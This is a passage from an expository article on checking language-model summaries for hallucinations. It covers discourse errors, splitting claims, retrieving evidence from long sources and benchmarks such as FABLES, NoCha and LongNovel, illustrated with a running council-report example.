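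Splitting can also leave a claim unchecked. In KnowHalu's test, GPT-3.5 was given a sentence that said Field Marshal Montgomery had passed through "its gates" but didn't name the place. The model labelled the text incomplete and generated no questions about it. It also did not check a statement that shaving cream is the recommended treatment for jellyfish stings, which it labelled as containing no specific claim.

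### Errors between sentences

Missing context matters most when the error is in how statements connect, such as a "She" that refers to the wrong person or a "because" that gives the wrong cause. Pagnoni and colleagues, who examined 2,250 summaries, call these discourse errors and also include references to someone or something the summary never identifies. They separate discourse errors from mistakes within a statement, such as the wrong action, participant, time or place, and from statements that nobody can verify, including ungrammatical ones.

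Their examples of discourse errors use a short text about vaccines, which says that scientists had to sequence the DNA of the Ebola virus and later show successful clinical trials. One faulty summary puts the trials before the sequencing. Another says that "they" expect no COVID-19 vaccine this year, without having mentioned the scientists who made the prediction. A checker who looked only for trials, sequencing and a prediction would find all three in the source and miss both errors.

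Of the CNN/Daily Mail summaries in the study, 43 percent contained an error, most commonly a wrong participant or a wrong reference. The two newest systems made far fewer errors than most of the older ones, but a larger share of their errors were discourse errors. All these systems predate current language models, so the proportions may have changed.

Several detectors of the time were poor at finding discourse errors. Two of them generated questions about the summary and compared the answers found in the summary with those found in the article. They tended to score summaries with discourse errors better than summaries without them. The scores of FactCC, a detector trained on artificial mistakes that included swapped pronouns, were almost unrelated to these errors.

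A summary can have discourse errors even if it copies every word from the source. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied 1,600 summaries that 16 systems assembled from sentences or parts of sentences in 100 news articles. One article says that most climbers fail to reach the top of Everest but leave thousands of pounds of trash. The next sentence begins "That's why" and describes an Indian army team's plan to collect waste. One system copied the statement about failed climbs and the sentence beginning "That's why", but left out the statement about trash between them. The summary therefore gives the failed climbs as the reason for the army team's plan.

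The annotators found at least one of five problems in 30.3 percent of the summaries.

| Problem | Share of summaries |
|---|---|
| A pronoun or similar reference points to the wrong thing | 3.9% |
| A reference is ambiguous or points to nothing | 15.4% |
| A sentence or phrase connects wrongly to its neighbour | 1.1% |
| A sentence or phrase lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
| The selection misleads in some other way | 4.9% |

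Only the wrong references and wrong connections introduce claims that the source doesn't support, and together they affect at most 5 percent of summaries. The other problems leave the reader uncertain or with a false impression. A checker who follows the rule in the previous section would mark most of them as unclear or list them as omissions, so the 30 percent figure is not strictly a hallucination rate.

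Systems that picked sentences from throughout an article had more of these problems than one that copied the first three sentences, which usually belong together. The two systems with the most problems chose the sentences that best matched a human-written summary. Selecting sentences for good coverage can therefore lose context.

Zhang, Wan and Bansal also built a detector for these problems. To find wrong references, a program groups the words that refer to the same person or thing, first in the article and then in the summary. It flags a pronoun that belongs to different groups in the two texts. Of the 32 summaries it flagged, 28 had the error, but people had found the error in 60, so the program missed more than half. The method could in principle catch "She" in the Norbridge summary, because the same sentence appears in the report. It can't check a pronoun in a sentence the model has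 reworded.

The 16 systems kept the copied sentences in their original order, so the errors came from what was missing around them. Changing the order can also mislead readers. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (2025) points out that reordering true statements can reverse the cause and effect they imply. In the Norbridge report, Bell questions the cost and Reyes then defends the plan. A summary that put the defence first would suggest that Reyes had failed to convince Bell. The paper proposes DoveScore, a measure that checks individual facts and whether events appear in the right order.

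### Rewriting claims so that they stand alone

The usual remedy for lost context is decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that it keeps its meaning outside the original text. For example, "She promised to publish the full estimate" becomes "Joan Bell promised to publish the full estimate". A rewrite can add too little context or too much.

Gunjal and Durrett say a rewritten claim must identify its people, events and circumstances uniquely, and add as little as possible to do so. Their example is a claim about Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer. Her name alone could match an article about someone else called Ann Jansson, and adding "the Swedish footballer" is enough to identify her. Adding her date of birth and club as well gives the checker two more details to verify, and many true articles about her won't mention them.

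Let E(*m*) be the set of documents that fully support a rewritten claim *m*. Among rewrites that make the meaning clear, the best one has the largest E(*m*). A summary usually has only one source document, so in practice the rule means adding no unnecessary details, since each one could make a correct claim fail the check.

To measure how often rewriting adds too much, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT's answers. They generated passages that supported every fact in an answer except one, then looked for claims that a passage supported in their original form but not after rewriting. For example, "the album was released in 2018" had become a claim about a *compilation* album, and the passage didn't say it was a compilation. After manual review, they concluded that a simple rewriting prompt had added too much to 9.6 percent of claims, compared with 1.7 percent for a stricter prompt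 from SAFE, a fact-checking system. At 9.6 percent, a twelve-claim summary would have about one such claim.

They then tested for too little context, using 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A claim counted as correctly judged only if the detector matched the human verdict and relied on the right person's article. The "molecular" method in the table first asks a model what makes the name ambiguous, then adds only enough context to resolve the ambiguity.

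| Form of the claim | Accuracy | Accuracy on unsupported claims | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, not rewritten | 68.7% | 22.4% | 7.6 |
| Simple rewrite | 76.2% | 33.6% | 15.6 |
| SAFE rewrite | 73.4% | 31.9% | 9.9 |
| Molecular rewrite | 74.7% | 38.8% | 15.0 |

All three rewriting methods helped, but even the best left more than 60 percent of the unsupported claims misjudged. People examined 25 rewritten claims from each method and found that 52 percent of the molecular ones had the right amount of context, compared with 24 percent for SAFE and 16 percent for the simple prompt. The biographies don't test cases where "she" or "they" could mean any of several people. Such cases are common in summaries of a single document, which rarely involve two people with the same name.

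### What splitting loses and invents

Metropolitansky and Larson's method, Claimify, handles ambiguity before it splits sentences into claims. A language model first removes unverifiable content, such as opinions. It then looks for words with an unclear reference and for sentences with two possible structures. In one example, AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, which may or may not mean that both advances happened at both companies. If the surrounding text doesn't settle the meaning, Claimify leaves the sentence out. Otherwise, the model splits it into claims and puts any context it has inferred in square brackets.

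The brackets are also useful for summaries because they show which words the splitter added. Leaving out ambiguous sentences is less suitable, because someone checking a summary needs to know that a sentence is unclear. If it is missing from the list, the checker can't distinguish it from a sentence without faults.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with three other methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft Copilot, using the same model to run all four.

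| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that the original text supports | Verifiable content covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% |

VeriScore rarely distorted a claim but missed 44 percent of the verifiable content, so a checker relying on it would never see the errors there. DnD covered the most, but about 11 percent of its claims did not follow from the text they came from. If such distortions occurred independently, a twelve-claim summary would have a 75 percent chance of containing at least one, compared with 11 percent for Claimify. The checker might then blame the summary for the splitter's mistake. These percentages depend on a judge model whose verdicts differed from the researchers' on 5 of 80 claims, so the gap between 99 and 97 percent means little,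 though the gap between Claimify's 99 percent and DnD's 89 percent is more convincing.

One way to test whether missing context matters is to write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search the web for evidence on both versions and compare the verdicts. In a test using Google, the verdicts differed for 11.5 percent of the claims extracted by Claimify and for 12 to 13 percent of those extracted by the three other methods. Claimify's advantage is small, and all four methods regularly lose context that matters.

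Sometimes a shortened claim gets the same verdict as the original, but for the wrong reason. One text describes a man named Miller as the architect of a president's immigration policies. If this is shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", the claim could be marked as supported because of an article about someone who designs buildings.

### Keeping the link in the claim

Resolving names and pronouns doesn't preserve a link such as "because", so the splitter has to treat the link itself as something to check. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) prompts a model to identify the relationships in a sentence before dividing it, and uses a separate checklist to test whether the resulting claims still express them.

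*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) stores the link separately. It reduces a claim to a core of subject, relation and object, and attaches qualifiers for details such as time, place, cause and sequence. One example is the claim that France had 64.5 million people in 2026, not counting its overseas departments. The core is that France has 64.5 million people, and the year and the exclusion are qualifiers. If only the year is wrong, a method that keeps the sentence whole marks all of it wrong, while *TriQua* marks one of the three parts wrong.

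The last sentence of the Norbridge summary would have the core "the council put off its vote" and the qualifier "cause: two swimming clubs' request". The core would pass, and the qualifier, which contains the error, would fail.

On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, TriQua's scores, using the largest Qwen model, differed from scores based on human labels by an average of 8.2 percentage points. The average difference was 8.5 points for RefChecker, which uses cores without qualifiers, and 9.0 for VeriScore. The improvement is small, but these scores measure a text's overall accuracy, not how many false causes each method caught, and biographies may contain few false causes.

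### Discourse structure in long summaries

Zhong and Litman used rhetorical structure theory to predict where errors would occur from the structure of the text. The theory divides a text into short units, roughly clauses, and joins them in a tree. Labels on the tree record how the units relate, for example by contrast or condition, and which unit is the main one.

The first analysis covered 3,138 sentences from summaries of scientific papers and government reports, in which people had marked the errors. Of the sentences without errors, 23 percent consisted of a single unit, compared with 10 percent of those with a wrong participant and none of those with a wrong reference. Sentences with wrong links were single units as often as correct sentences were, but they were more entangled with their neighbours. The parser, the program that builds the tree, divided 14 percent of them between two branches,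 compared with 8 percent of the correct sentences.

The method, StructScore, changes two things about sentence-by-sentence checking. First, it adjusts the score *s* that a detector gives each sentence, which lies between 0 and 1:

adjusted score = (*s*^(1 + average depth score − sentence's depth score))^(1 + *h*)

The depth score measures how prominent the sentence is in the summary's tree, and *h* is the height of the sentence's own part of the tree. For a sentence of average prominence, a score of 0.8 stays the same if the sentence is a single unit (*h* = 0) but falls to 0.8³, or about 0.51, if *h* is 2. Complex and less prominent sentences therefore need stronger support to pass.

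Second, StructScore cuts the source document where its discourse tree divides, instead of every few hundred words, so related passages stay together. The table shows the AUC when Zhong and Litman added each change to MiniCheck's sentence-by-sentence scores.

| Summaries of | By sentence | With adjusted scores | With source cut along its tree | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government reports | 83.2 | 84.8 | 87.5 | 88.1 |
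| Scientific papers (ArXiv) | 78.7 | 79.4 | 85.2 | 86.3 |
| Chemistry papers | 59.7 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 63.1 |
| Meetings | 60.7 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 60.7 |
| Sets of news articles | 57.7 | 56.8 | 44.8 | 38.5 |
| Legal opinions | 61.1 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 72.6 |

Most of the gain comes from splitting the source differently, which helps the detector find evidence but doesn't address links within the summary. Adjusting the scores adds a point or two at best. For sets of news articles, the new splits made the detector worse than guessing. Because of that one collection, the average over the first five rows hardly changes. It is 68.0 with sentence splitting, 68.4 with the new splits and 67.3 with both changes. The result for legal opinions comes from only 50 summaries.

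Zhong and Litman also acknowledge that StructScore ignores the type of relation between units. It would lower the score of the Norbridge sentence with "because" for being complex, even if the reason were correct. The method is more useful for choosing which sentences to read closely than for judging the links in them.

### Splitting the Norbridge summary

The next table shows the four sentences of the Norbridge summary split into claims in two ways, with the rule from the previous section applied to each claim.

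| Careless split | Verdict | Careful split | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norbridge has 9,000 people | Addition | Norbridge has 9,000 people | Addition |
| Councillors discussed a £400,000 plan to repair the pool | Pass | Councillors discussed a £400,000 plan to repair the pool | Pass |
| Joan Bell questioned the cost | Pass | Joan Bell questioned the cost | Pass |
| She promised to publish the full estimate | Pass | [Joan Bell] promised to publish the full estimate | Error |
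| The repairs will close the pool for six months | Error | The repairs will close the pool for six months | Error |
| The council put off its vote | Pass | The council put off its vote | Pass |
| Two swimming clubs asked the council to keep the pool open over the summer | Pass | Two swimming clubs asked the council to keep the pool open over the summer | Pass |
| (no claim) | | The clubs' request was the reason for the delay | Error |

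Checking the claims from the careless split finds one error in seven, or 14 percent, while checking those from the careful split finds three in eight, or 38 percent. In the careless split, on the left, "She promised to publish the full estimate" passes because the report contains the same words. The false reason is never checked, because the split drops the word linking the two halves of the sentence, and each half is true on its own.

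The checker should replace pronouns before splitting the summary into claims, using only the summary to work out what they refer to. A person or model that can see the report will naturally replace "She" with "Ana Reyes", which corrects the error before anyone has checked it. If the summary had named both women and a reader couldn't tell which one "She" meant, the claim would be unclear.

Each linking word, such as "because", "after", "but" or "so", needs its own claim in addition to the statements it joins. This can count one mistake twice. Suppose a summary gives a reason why the council put off a vote. If the council never put it off, the claim that it did and the claim about the reason are both false, but the checker should record a single error.

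Some links between claims are implied without a linking word. Suppose the summary had read: "Two swimming clubs asked the council to keep the pool open over the summer. The council put off its vote." Many readers would infer that the request caused the delay, but no list of claims would contain that link. Zhang, Wan and Bansal left unstated links out of their study, partly because they expected them to be too ambiguous to label. A checker can find these links only by rereading the whole summary after checking the claims.

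## Finding the evidence in a long source

After splitting a summary into claims, the checker has to find the part of the source that bears on each one. This is usually quick for a short-form answer, because one passage is enough to check it. A claim in a summary may depend on sentences that are far apart, or on something appearing nowhere in the text. Both people and detectors have trouble checking such claims against a long source.

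### One sentence, several sentences or the whole text

The next table shows where a checker has to look in the Norbridge report to judge five claims. The first claim is the short answer, and the other four come from the summary.

| Claim | Where the checker has to look |
|---|---|
| The council will vote on 17 March | Sentence 10 |
| The repairs will close the pool for six months | Sentence 5 |
| Joan Bell promised to publish the full estimate | Sentences 3 and 4 |
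| The clubs' request was the reason for the delay | The whole report |
| Norbridge has 9,000 people | The whole report |

The promise is in sentence 4, but only sentence 3 shows that "She" is Ana Reyes. No passage supports the last two claims, because the report gives no reason for the delay and no population. A checker can be sure of that only after reading all ten sentences. One good passage is enough to pass a claim, but a checker has to search the whole source before failing one as baseless. Niu and colleagues' annotators marked more baseless information than conflicts, so this situation is common.

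*Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (2024) separates two kinds of difficulty. Scope is how much information a task needs, and dispersion is how hard that information is to find. Counting the syllables in a document, for instance, takes every word of it but no searching. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) turns the two ideas into formulas:

scope = length of the evidence ÷ length of the source

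dispersion = other text between the first and last pieces of evidence ÷ all other text

Suppose a source has 1,000 words and a claim depends on two 20-word sentences, one at words 101 to 120 and the other at words 881 to 900. The scope is 40 ÷ 1,000, or 4 percent. Of the 960 other words, 760 lie between the two sentences, so the dispersion is about 79 percent. If the sentences were next to each other, the scope would still be 4 percent but the dispersion would be zero. The formulas don't cover a claim that fails because something is missing, since it has no evidence to measure, but in practice its scope is the whole source.

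Some questions also need evidence from several parts of a source. One example in *Beyond Context Length* is which of two films came out first, and answering it requires two dates from different places. The 2024 paper likewise found that some question-answering tests need a single fact, while others need several facts from across a document. So the contrast with summaries holds only for questions that need a single fact.

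### What it takes people to check a book

Few people know any particular book well enough to check a summary of it. For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) therefore recruited 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 works of fiction for pleasure. The books were published in 2023 or 2024, so the models were unlikely to have been trained on them. Five models summarised the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. A reader labelled each claim faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, gave a reason and quoted evidence from the book.

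This took about 11 hours and cost $200 per book, or $5,200 in all. With about 120 claims per book, each claim took roughly five and a half minutes and cost roughly $1.65, not counting the time the readers had already spent reading the book. The readers found nothing to quote for 107 claims. One explained that for claims about writing style and intent, "an accurate citation would be the whole book". Another could tell at once whether a claim about the scars of colonialism was true, but struggled to find a passage that proved it.

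Kim and colleagues examined 205 of the unfaithful claims. The book directly contradicted 37 percent of them, as when a summary said a character had a brief affair with a man who was her husband. Checking half of the 205 claims required indirect reasoning. For example, the reader rejected one summary's claim of tension between two characters because nothing in their encounter implied it.

Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, had 23 readers write 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books for a test called NoCha. The books average about 98,500 words, and each pair has a true claim and a false one about the same event or character. Five readers were volunteers and the others earned $3 to $5 per pair. The dataset cost $3,330 in total. New readers of six of the books labelled 152 of the claims as true or false, and 148 of their labels (97.4 percent) matched the expected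 ones.

For 121 of the pairs, annotators also recorded how much of the book a person would need to judge the claims. The table shows the results and the share of pairs that models judged correctly. A pair counts as correct only if the model is right about both claims, so guessing would give 25 percent.

| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Six models, whole book | GPT-4o, 5 excerpts | GPT-4o, 50 excerpts |
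|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| One longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

Nearly half of the pairs depended on the whole book, and models did worst on those. The first row covers only 15 pairs, so its percentages are rough. Readers wrote most of these claims for a test, so a real summary may have a different mix of claims.

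GPT-4o was the best model in 2024, judging 55.8 percent of pairs correctly over the whole test. This isn't directly comparable with the readers' 97.4 percent, which is for single claims. GPT-4o judged roughly 77 percent of single claims correctly. If the readers' mistakes were independent, they would get about 95 percent of pairs right.

*CLIPPER* (Pham, Chang and Iyyer, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, led on NoCha with 67.4 percent as of February 2025. Pham and colleagues also trained small models to check claims about books. To make training examples cheaply, they had a model outline each chapter and then generated true and false claims from the outlines. Training raised Llama-3.1-8B from 28 to 76 percent on their own test claims, but only from 16.5 to 32.2 percent on NoCha. They think this is because NoCha's claims often depend on details that an outline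 leaves out. If so, a checker can use an outline to find the right chapter but still has to read the chapter itself.

### Reading the whole source at once

The simplest automatic method is to give a model the entire source and one claim. The model could then, in principle, connect distant passages or confirm that something is absent, but in practice the extra text causes mistakes. Karpinska and colleagues had models judge the same claims about four collections of short stories twice, once with only the relevant story and once with the whole collection. Claude 3 Opus's accuracy on pairs was up to 44.5 points lower with the whole collection. The drop was smaller for GPT-4o, and the Gemini models were fairly robust.

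A correct verdict doesn't show that the model found the evidence, either. Three of the researchers read the models' explanations for books they knew. When the verdict was correct, the explanation was still wrong 17 percent of the time for Claude 3 Opus and 66 percent for Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4o rightly rejected one claim about a thriller but supported its verdict with a sentence that isn't in the book. A checker who relies on a model to find evidence should therefore look up every quotation in the source.

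### Cutting the source into chunks

A second method splits the source into chunks, scores the claim against each one, and keeps the highest score or the average of the highest few. This covers the whole source while keeping each passage short. But it fails when no single chunk contains all the evidence.

*VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example of a claim that a company acquired two start-ups in 2020 as part of its expansion into healthcare. One text mentions the first acquisition, another mentions the second, and a third describes the company's strategy for that year. Together the texts support the claim, but a detector that checks the claim against each text separately will find it unsupported every time.

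Splitting a source into chunks can also separate pronouns from the names they refer to. A chunk that begins "He served as its CEO" doesn't show who served or where. The more chunks a source has, the more likely a false claim is to match one by accident.

### Retrieving likely passages

Retrieval avoids most of the reading by searching for the passages most likely to matter. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, describe a common version:

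1. A program converts each sentence of the summary and the source into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each summary sentence, it picks the *K* source sentences with the most similar numbers.
3. It adds the neighbouring sentences on both sides of each one, which makes *K* snippets.
4. A detector scores the summary sentence against each snippet separately.
5. The highest of these scores becomes the sentence's score.

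The last step has the same weakness as chunking, because the detector never processes two snippets together. Mujahid and colleagues ran six detectors this way on summaries of science fiction, court judgments and computer science papers. The detectors were less reliable on sentences that resembled many parts of the source. Such sentences are common in summaries, which condense scattered material. Adding more neighbouring text made the scores more stable for some kinds of document but not all. The study mainly tested whether scores stayed the same when GPT-4o reworded a summary without changing its meaning, so it measured consistency more than accuracy.

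Similarity is also a poor guide when one fact is needed to recognise another. Checking the claim that the councillor who drew up the pool plan promised to publish the estimate takes two sentences from the Norbridge report. A search will easily find the one with the promise, but it calls the councillor only "She", and the sentence that identifies her doesn't mention a promise. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) measured how many passages a system must retrieve to be sure of having all the evidence for every question in a test. The number grew only moderately with the length of the text when one fact was enough, but when a question needed two facts, the system had to retrieve the top 890 passages from a text of a million tokens, compared with the more usual five or ten.

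A true claim can also look like a hallucination if the search misses the evidence for it. Karpinska and colleagues gave GPT-4o excerpts chosen by BM25, a standard formula that ranks passages by the words they share with the query. With five excerpts, the model correctly rejected 90 percent of the false claims but accepted only 34 percent of the true ones. With 50, it rejected 80 percent of the false claims and accepted 66 percent of the true ones. Someone checking a summary with too few excerpts would wrongly flag many true claims.

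### Comparing the methods

Metropolitansky and Larson compared the methods on new summaries of 22 books from the 2024 study by Kim and colleagues. The books averaged 118,000 tokens, and the summaries contained 734 claims. In the earlier study, people had labelled about half of the information, and Metropolitansky and Larson labelled the rest. AlignScore, like MiniCheck, is a small trained detector.

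| Method | Unsupported claims caught | Supported claims passed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole book, GPT-4.1 Mini | 17.7% | 98.7% | 58.2% |
| Whole book, Gemini 1.5 Pro | 31.2% | 90.3% | 60.8% |
| Chunks of 350 tokens, AlignScore | 61.5% | 73.6% | 67.5% |
| Chunks of 32,000 tokens, MiniCheck | 60.4% | 77.7% | 69.0% |
| 15 retrieved passages, GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| VeriTrail, quick to reject, GPT-4o | 86.5% | 82.8% | 84.6% |
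| VeriTrail, slow to reject, GPT-4o | 70.8% | 96.4% | 83.6% |

The two models that read whole books missed most of the unsupported claims. Checking claims against chunks of the book or retrieved passages caught far more, but also raised more false alarms. Part of the difference must come from the models, because GPT-4o judged claims against the retrieved passages, while other models read the whole books.

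In two earlier studies that kept the model the same, reading the whole book worked better than reading selected passages. On the books that fitted into its input, GPT-4o judged about 58 percent of NoCha's pairs correctly with the whole text and 51 percent with 50 excerpts. In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo's F1 on unfaithful claims was 0.39 with the whole book and 0.25 with five retrieved passages. Those five passages came to only about 1 percent of a typical book, though, and the test had 69 unfaithful claims. Neither result rules out that a better search would do better than reading the whole book.

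Kim and colleagues also gave GPT-4 Turbo the passages that the human readers had quoted as evidence. Its F1 score was 0.26, hardly better than with BM25's passages. The readers knew the rest of the book when they chose these short quotations, but the model was given only the quotations. Retrieving the right sentence may therefore not help without enough of the surrounding text.

VeriTrail, the method with the best results in the table, follows the summary's own history. Programs often summarise a book in stages: a model summarises each chunk, merges those summaries into longer-range ones and continues until one remains. VeriTrail works backwards through the stages:

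1. A model reads the texts that went into the final summary and picks the numbered sentences that bear on the claim.
2. It decides whether they support the claim.
3. If they do, the program moves to the earlier texts behind those sentences. If they don't, it moves to the texts behind everything the model has just read, in case the model overlooked something.
4. The process repeats until it reaches the book itself, or stops after a set number of "unsupported" verdicts in a row.

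The "quick to reject" version in the table stops after one such verdict and the "slow" version after three. Because the model returns sentence numbers and the program discards any that don't exist, the method can't produce an invented quotation. The trail also shows at which stage an error probably entered. But the method needs all the intermediate summaries, so a reader who receives only the final one can't use it.

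### Checking summaries of novels at four lengths

*LongNovel* (August 2026) tests whether detectors get worse as the source grows. It has summaries of Chinese and English fiction at four source lengths, from about 16,000 to 100,000 tokens.

For the Chinese part, 16 annotators wrote and revised summaries of short sections of 29 novels. The English part uses existing human summaries of book chapters. The researchers joined consecutive sections until the text reached the target length, joined the matching summaries, and had Gemini 3 Pro compress the combined summary to between 900 and 1,500 words. Most of the faithful summaries in the test were made this way.

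The hallucinated summaries came from two sources. Some contain natural errors: three models wrote summaries, two others scored them, and a sixth made the final decision. The rest contain planted errors, which models inserted into human-written summaries on instruction. There are eight types of error:

- a wrong person, place or organisation
- a wrong number
- a wrong relationship between characters
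- a statement turned into its opposite
- an event with a changed action or outcome
- events in the wrong order
- a false cause
- an invented event

The test set has 600 summaries, half of them hallucinated, with 200 at each of the two shorter lengths and 100 at each of the longer ones. Two researchers checked 204 of them by hand, and their agreement was 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Each detector scored each summary as a whole from 0 to 5, and a score below 3 counted as detecting a hallucination. The table shows balanced accuracy, with 95 percent confidence intervals in brackets where the paper gives them.

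| Detector | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% (76–90) | 83.0% (75–90) |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% (73–88) | 74.0% (65–82) |
| DeepSeek-r1 | 77.5% | 73.5% | 64.0% (58–71) | 68.0% (61–75) |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.5% | 73.5% | 68.0% (61–75) | 67.0% (60–74) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% (59–77) | 67.0% (58–76) |
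| Qwen3-32B | 59.0% | 57.5% | 59.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained on this task | 77.5% | 79.5% | 75.0% | 72.0% |

Most detectors did worse at 100,000 tokens than at 16,000. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 8.5 points and GPT-5.2 lost 4.5, but DeepSeek-v4-flash gained 4.5. By a rough calculation from the sample sizes, chance could explain each of these changes, so the evidence that length harms any particular model is weaker than it looks from the table. The 16-point gap between DeepSeek-v4-flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the longest length is harder to put down to chance, so the choice of detector seems to matter more than the length of the source.

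The prompt also affects scores. Asking for a step-by-step analysis first raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's score at 100,000 tokens from 67 to 75 percent but lowered DeepSeek-v3's from 67 to 61. Most models did better when the summary came after the novel in the prompt rather than before it.

Across the four source lengths, the target for the summary rises from 900 to 1,500 words, so a detector with a longer source also has more claims to check. The mix of errors changes too. Of the 300 hallucinated summaries, 156 have planted errors, but the share is 48 percent at 16,000 tokens, 61 percent at 32,000, 54 percent at 64,000 and 40 percent at 100,000. If planted errors are easier or harder to spot than natural ones, the changing mix would shift the scores for reasons unrelated to length. A benchmark in which half the errors are planted also can't show how well a detector would do on the mistakes that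 models make by themselves.

Some types of error were much harder to find than others. GPT-5.2 identified 83 percent of the wrong numbers but only 36 percent of the events in the wrong order, and false causes were also among the hardest for the models as a group. A wrong number usually conflicts with one sentence in the source, but to notice that two events are in the wrong order, a detector has to find both and compare their positions.

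*LongNovel* also tried retrieval at the two longer lengths. The program cut each summary into pieces of about 75 characters and matched them to blocks of the novel, moving forward through the story as the summary did. If a piece failed the check against its part of the novel, the detector checked it again with the full text. The whole summary failed if any piece failed both checks.

Retrieval raised GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy slightly, from 81 to 83 percent at 64,000 tokens and from 74 to 75 percent at 100,000. DeepSeek-v3 fell to about the level of guessing, from 68 to 51 percent at 64,000 tokens (53 in the paper's text) and from 67 to 50 percent at 100,000. The researchers attribute this drop to false verdicts that accumulate over many small pieces, and DeepSeek-v3 did improve with larger pieces. Retrieval didn't save much reading either. The average input was still 36,000 to 38,000 tokens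 for the 64,000-token novels and about 59,000 for the longest ones.

### When a complete source makes checking easier

There is a good argument that summaries are easier to check than answers. The checker has the complete source and never has to look anything up elsewhere. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, chose summaries for their study of hallucination detection partly for this reason. They write that the information comes directly from the given text and needs no interpretation, which makes hallucinations "easier to detect".

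The argument that having a source makes summaries easier to check is strongest when they are compared with closed-book answers, especially long ones. Someone checking an essay that a model wrote from memory has to find evidence for each claim and decide whether to trust that evidence. A search that finds nothing proves little, because the evidence may exist elsewhere. If a summary gives a population for Norbridge, a checker who has read the entire source and found no such figure can confidently mark the claim as an addition. Short closed-book answers are a partial exception because benchmarks include reference answers, though an ordinary user asking the same question has none.

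The argument fails when summaries are compared with open-book answers, because the source for those answers is just as complete. Long open-book answers are in the same position as summaries because they can also draw on several parts of the source.

Even for summaries, having the complete source helps most when it is short enough to read. Atasoy and colleagues used two collections of articles, averaging 359 and 383 words, which take about two minutes each to read. The summaries average 63 and 49 words. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the original human labels on 86 to 89 percent of the summaries. That is well above the best result in *LongNovel*, although the models, labels and errors all differ.

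Summaries of short sources can still be hard to check. In the smaller collection, the two models' judgements and the human label did not all match for 41 of 235 summaries, or 17 percent. Two people reviewed these cases and disagreed with each other on about one in eight. Both had the whole article, so they are more likely to have disagreed about what the evidence meant than about where to find it.

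## Judging whether the source supports a claim

After finding the evidence, a checker has to decide whether it supports the claim. Checking thousands of outputs requires a detector. Detectors trained on examples of hallucination tend to miss more errors in summaries than in answers. One from 2024 caught 76 percent of the faulty answers in its test but only 55 percent of the faulty summaries. Large language models used as judges do about equally well on both. Benchmarks with artificial errors have also often shown a gap between the two tasks, but at least one of them makes answers look easier to check than they are.

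### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two short texts and predicts whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Researchers train it on pairs that people have labelled. To check a summary, they use the source as the first text and a claim from the summary as the second.

Models that judge whether a source supports a claim are typically trained on pairs of texts only a sentence or two long, so they are unreliable on sources that may have hundreds of sentences. SummaC, a method from 2022, works around this by scoring each summary sentence against the individual sentences of the source and combining the scores.

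Such a method could catch one error in the Norbridge summary but would miss another. The summary says the repairs "will" close the pool, while the closest sentence in the report says "could", so a good entailment model should give that pair a low score. "She promised to publish the full estimate" would get a very high score because it appears word for word in the report, even though "She" now refers to the wrong councillor. A true claim could also get a low score if its evidence is spread over two sentences, just as it could when a source is split into chunks.

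Entailment models can also fail on material unlike their training pairs. Chundru and Biswas (2026) tested a ready-made one in *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, using HaluEval, a benchmark in which half of the outputs contain artificial errors. Its accuracy was 50 percent, the same as guessing. After they trained the underlying model on 21,000 of the benchmark's examples, accuracy rose to 91 percent. With only 2,100 examples the model learned almost nothing, and with about 5,300 it reached an F1 of 0.70.

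### Trained checkers

A trained checker learns from examples of the task, each with a source, a claim and a verdict. Human verdicts are expensive, so developers often have a large model write the examples. GPT-4 wrote the hallucinated examples for MiniCheck, the small detector that Wan and colleagues used.

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* compared several checkers on four collections of summaries. A version of MiniCheck with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) had an average balanced accuracy of 73.5 percent when it judged whole summaries. Vectara's HHEM, which has 110 million parameters, reached 65.8 percent. MiniCheck came fairly close to GPT-4o, a much more expensive model, which reached 77.4 percent with the best of three prompts.

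Most small checkers return a verdict without a reason. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, trained a checker with 8 billion parameters that also explains its verdicts. They did this in four steps:

1. A large model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote its reasoning, an explanation and a verdict for each training example.
2. A filter removed examples with a wrong verdict, examples whose explanation didn't make the right verdict more likely, and examples that didn't help with a varied set of other cases.
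3. The small model, Llama 3.1 8B, learned from the remaining examples.
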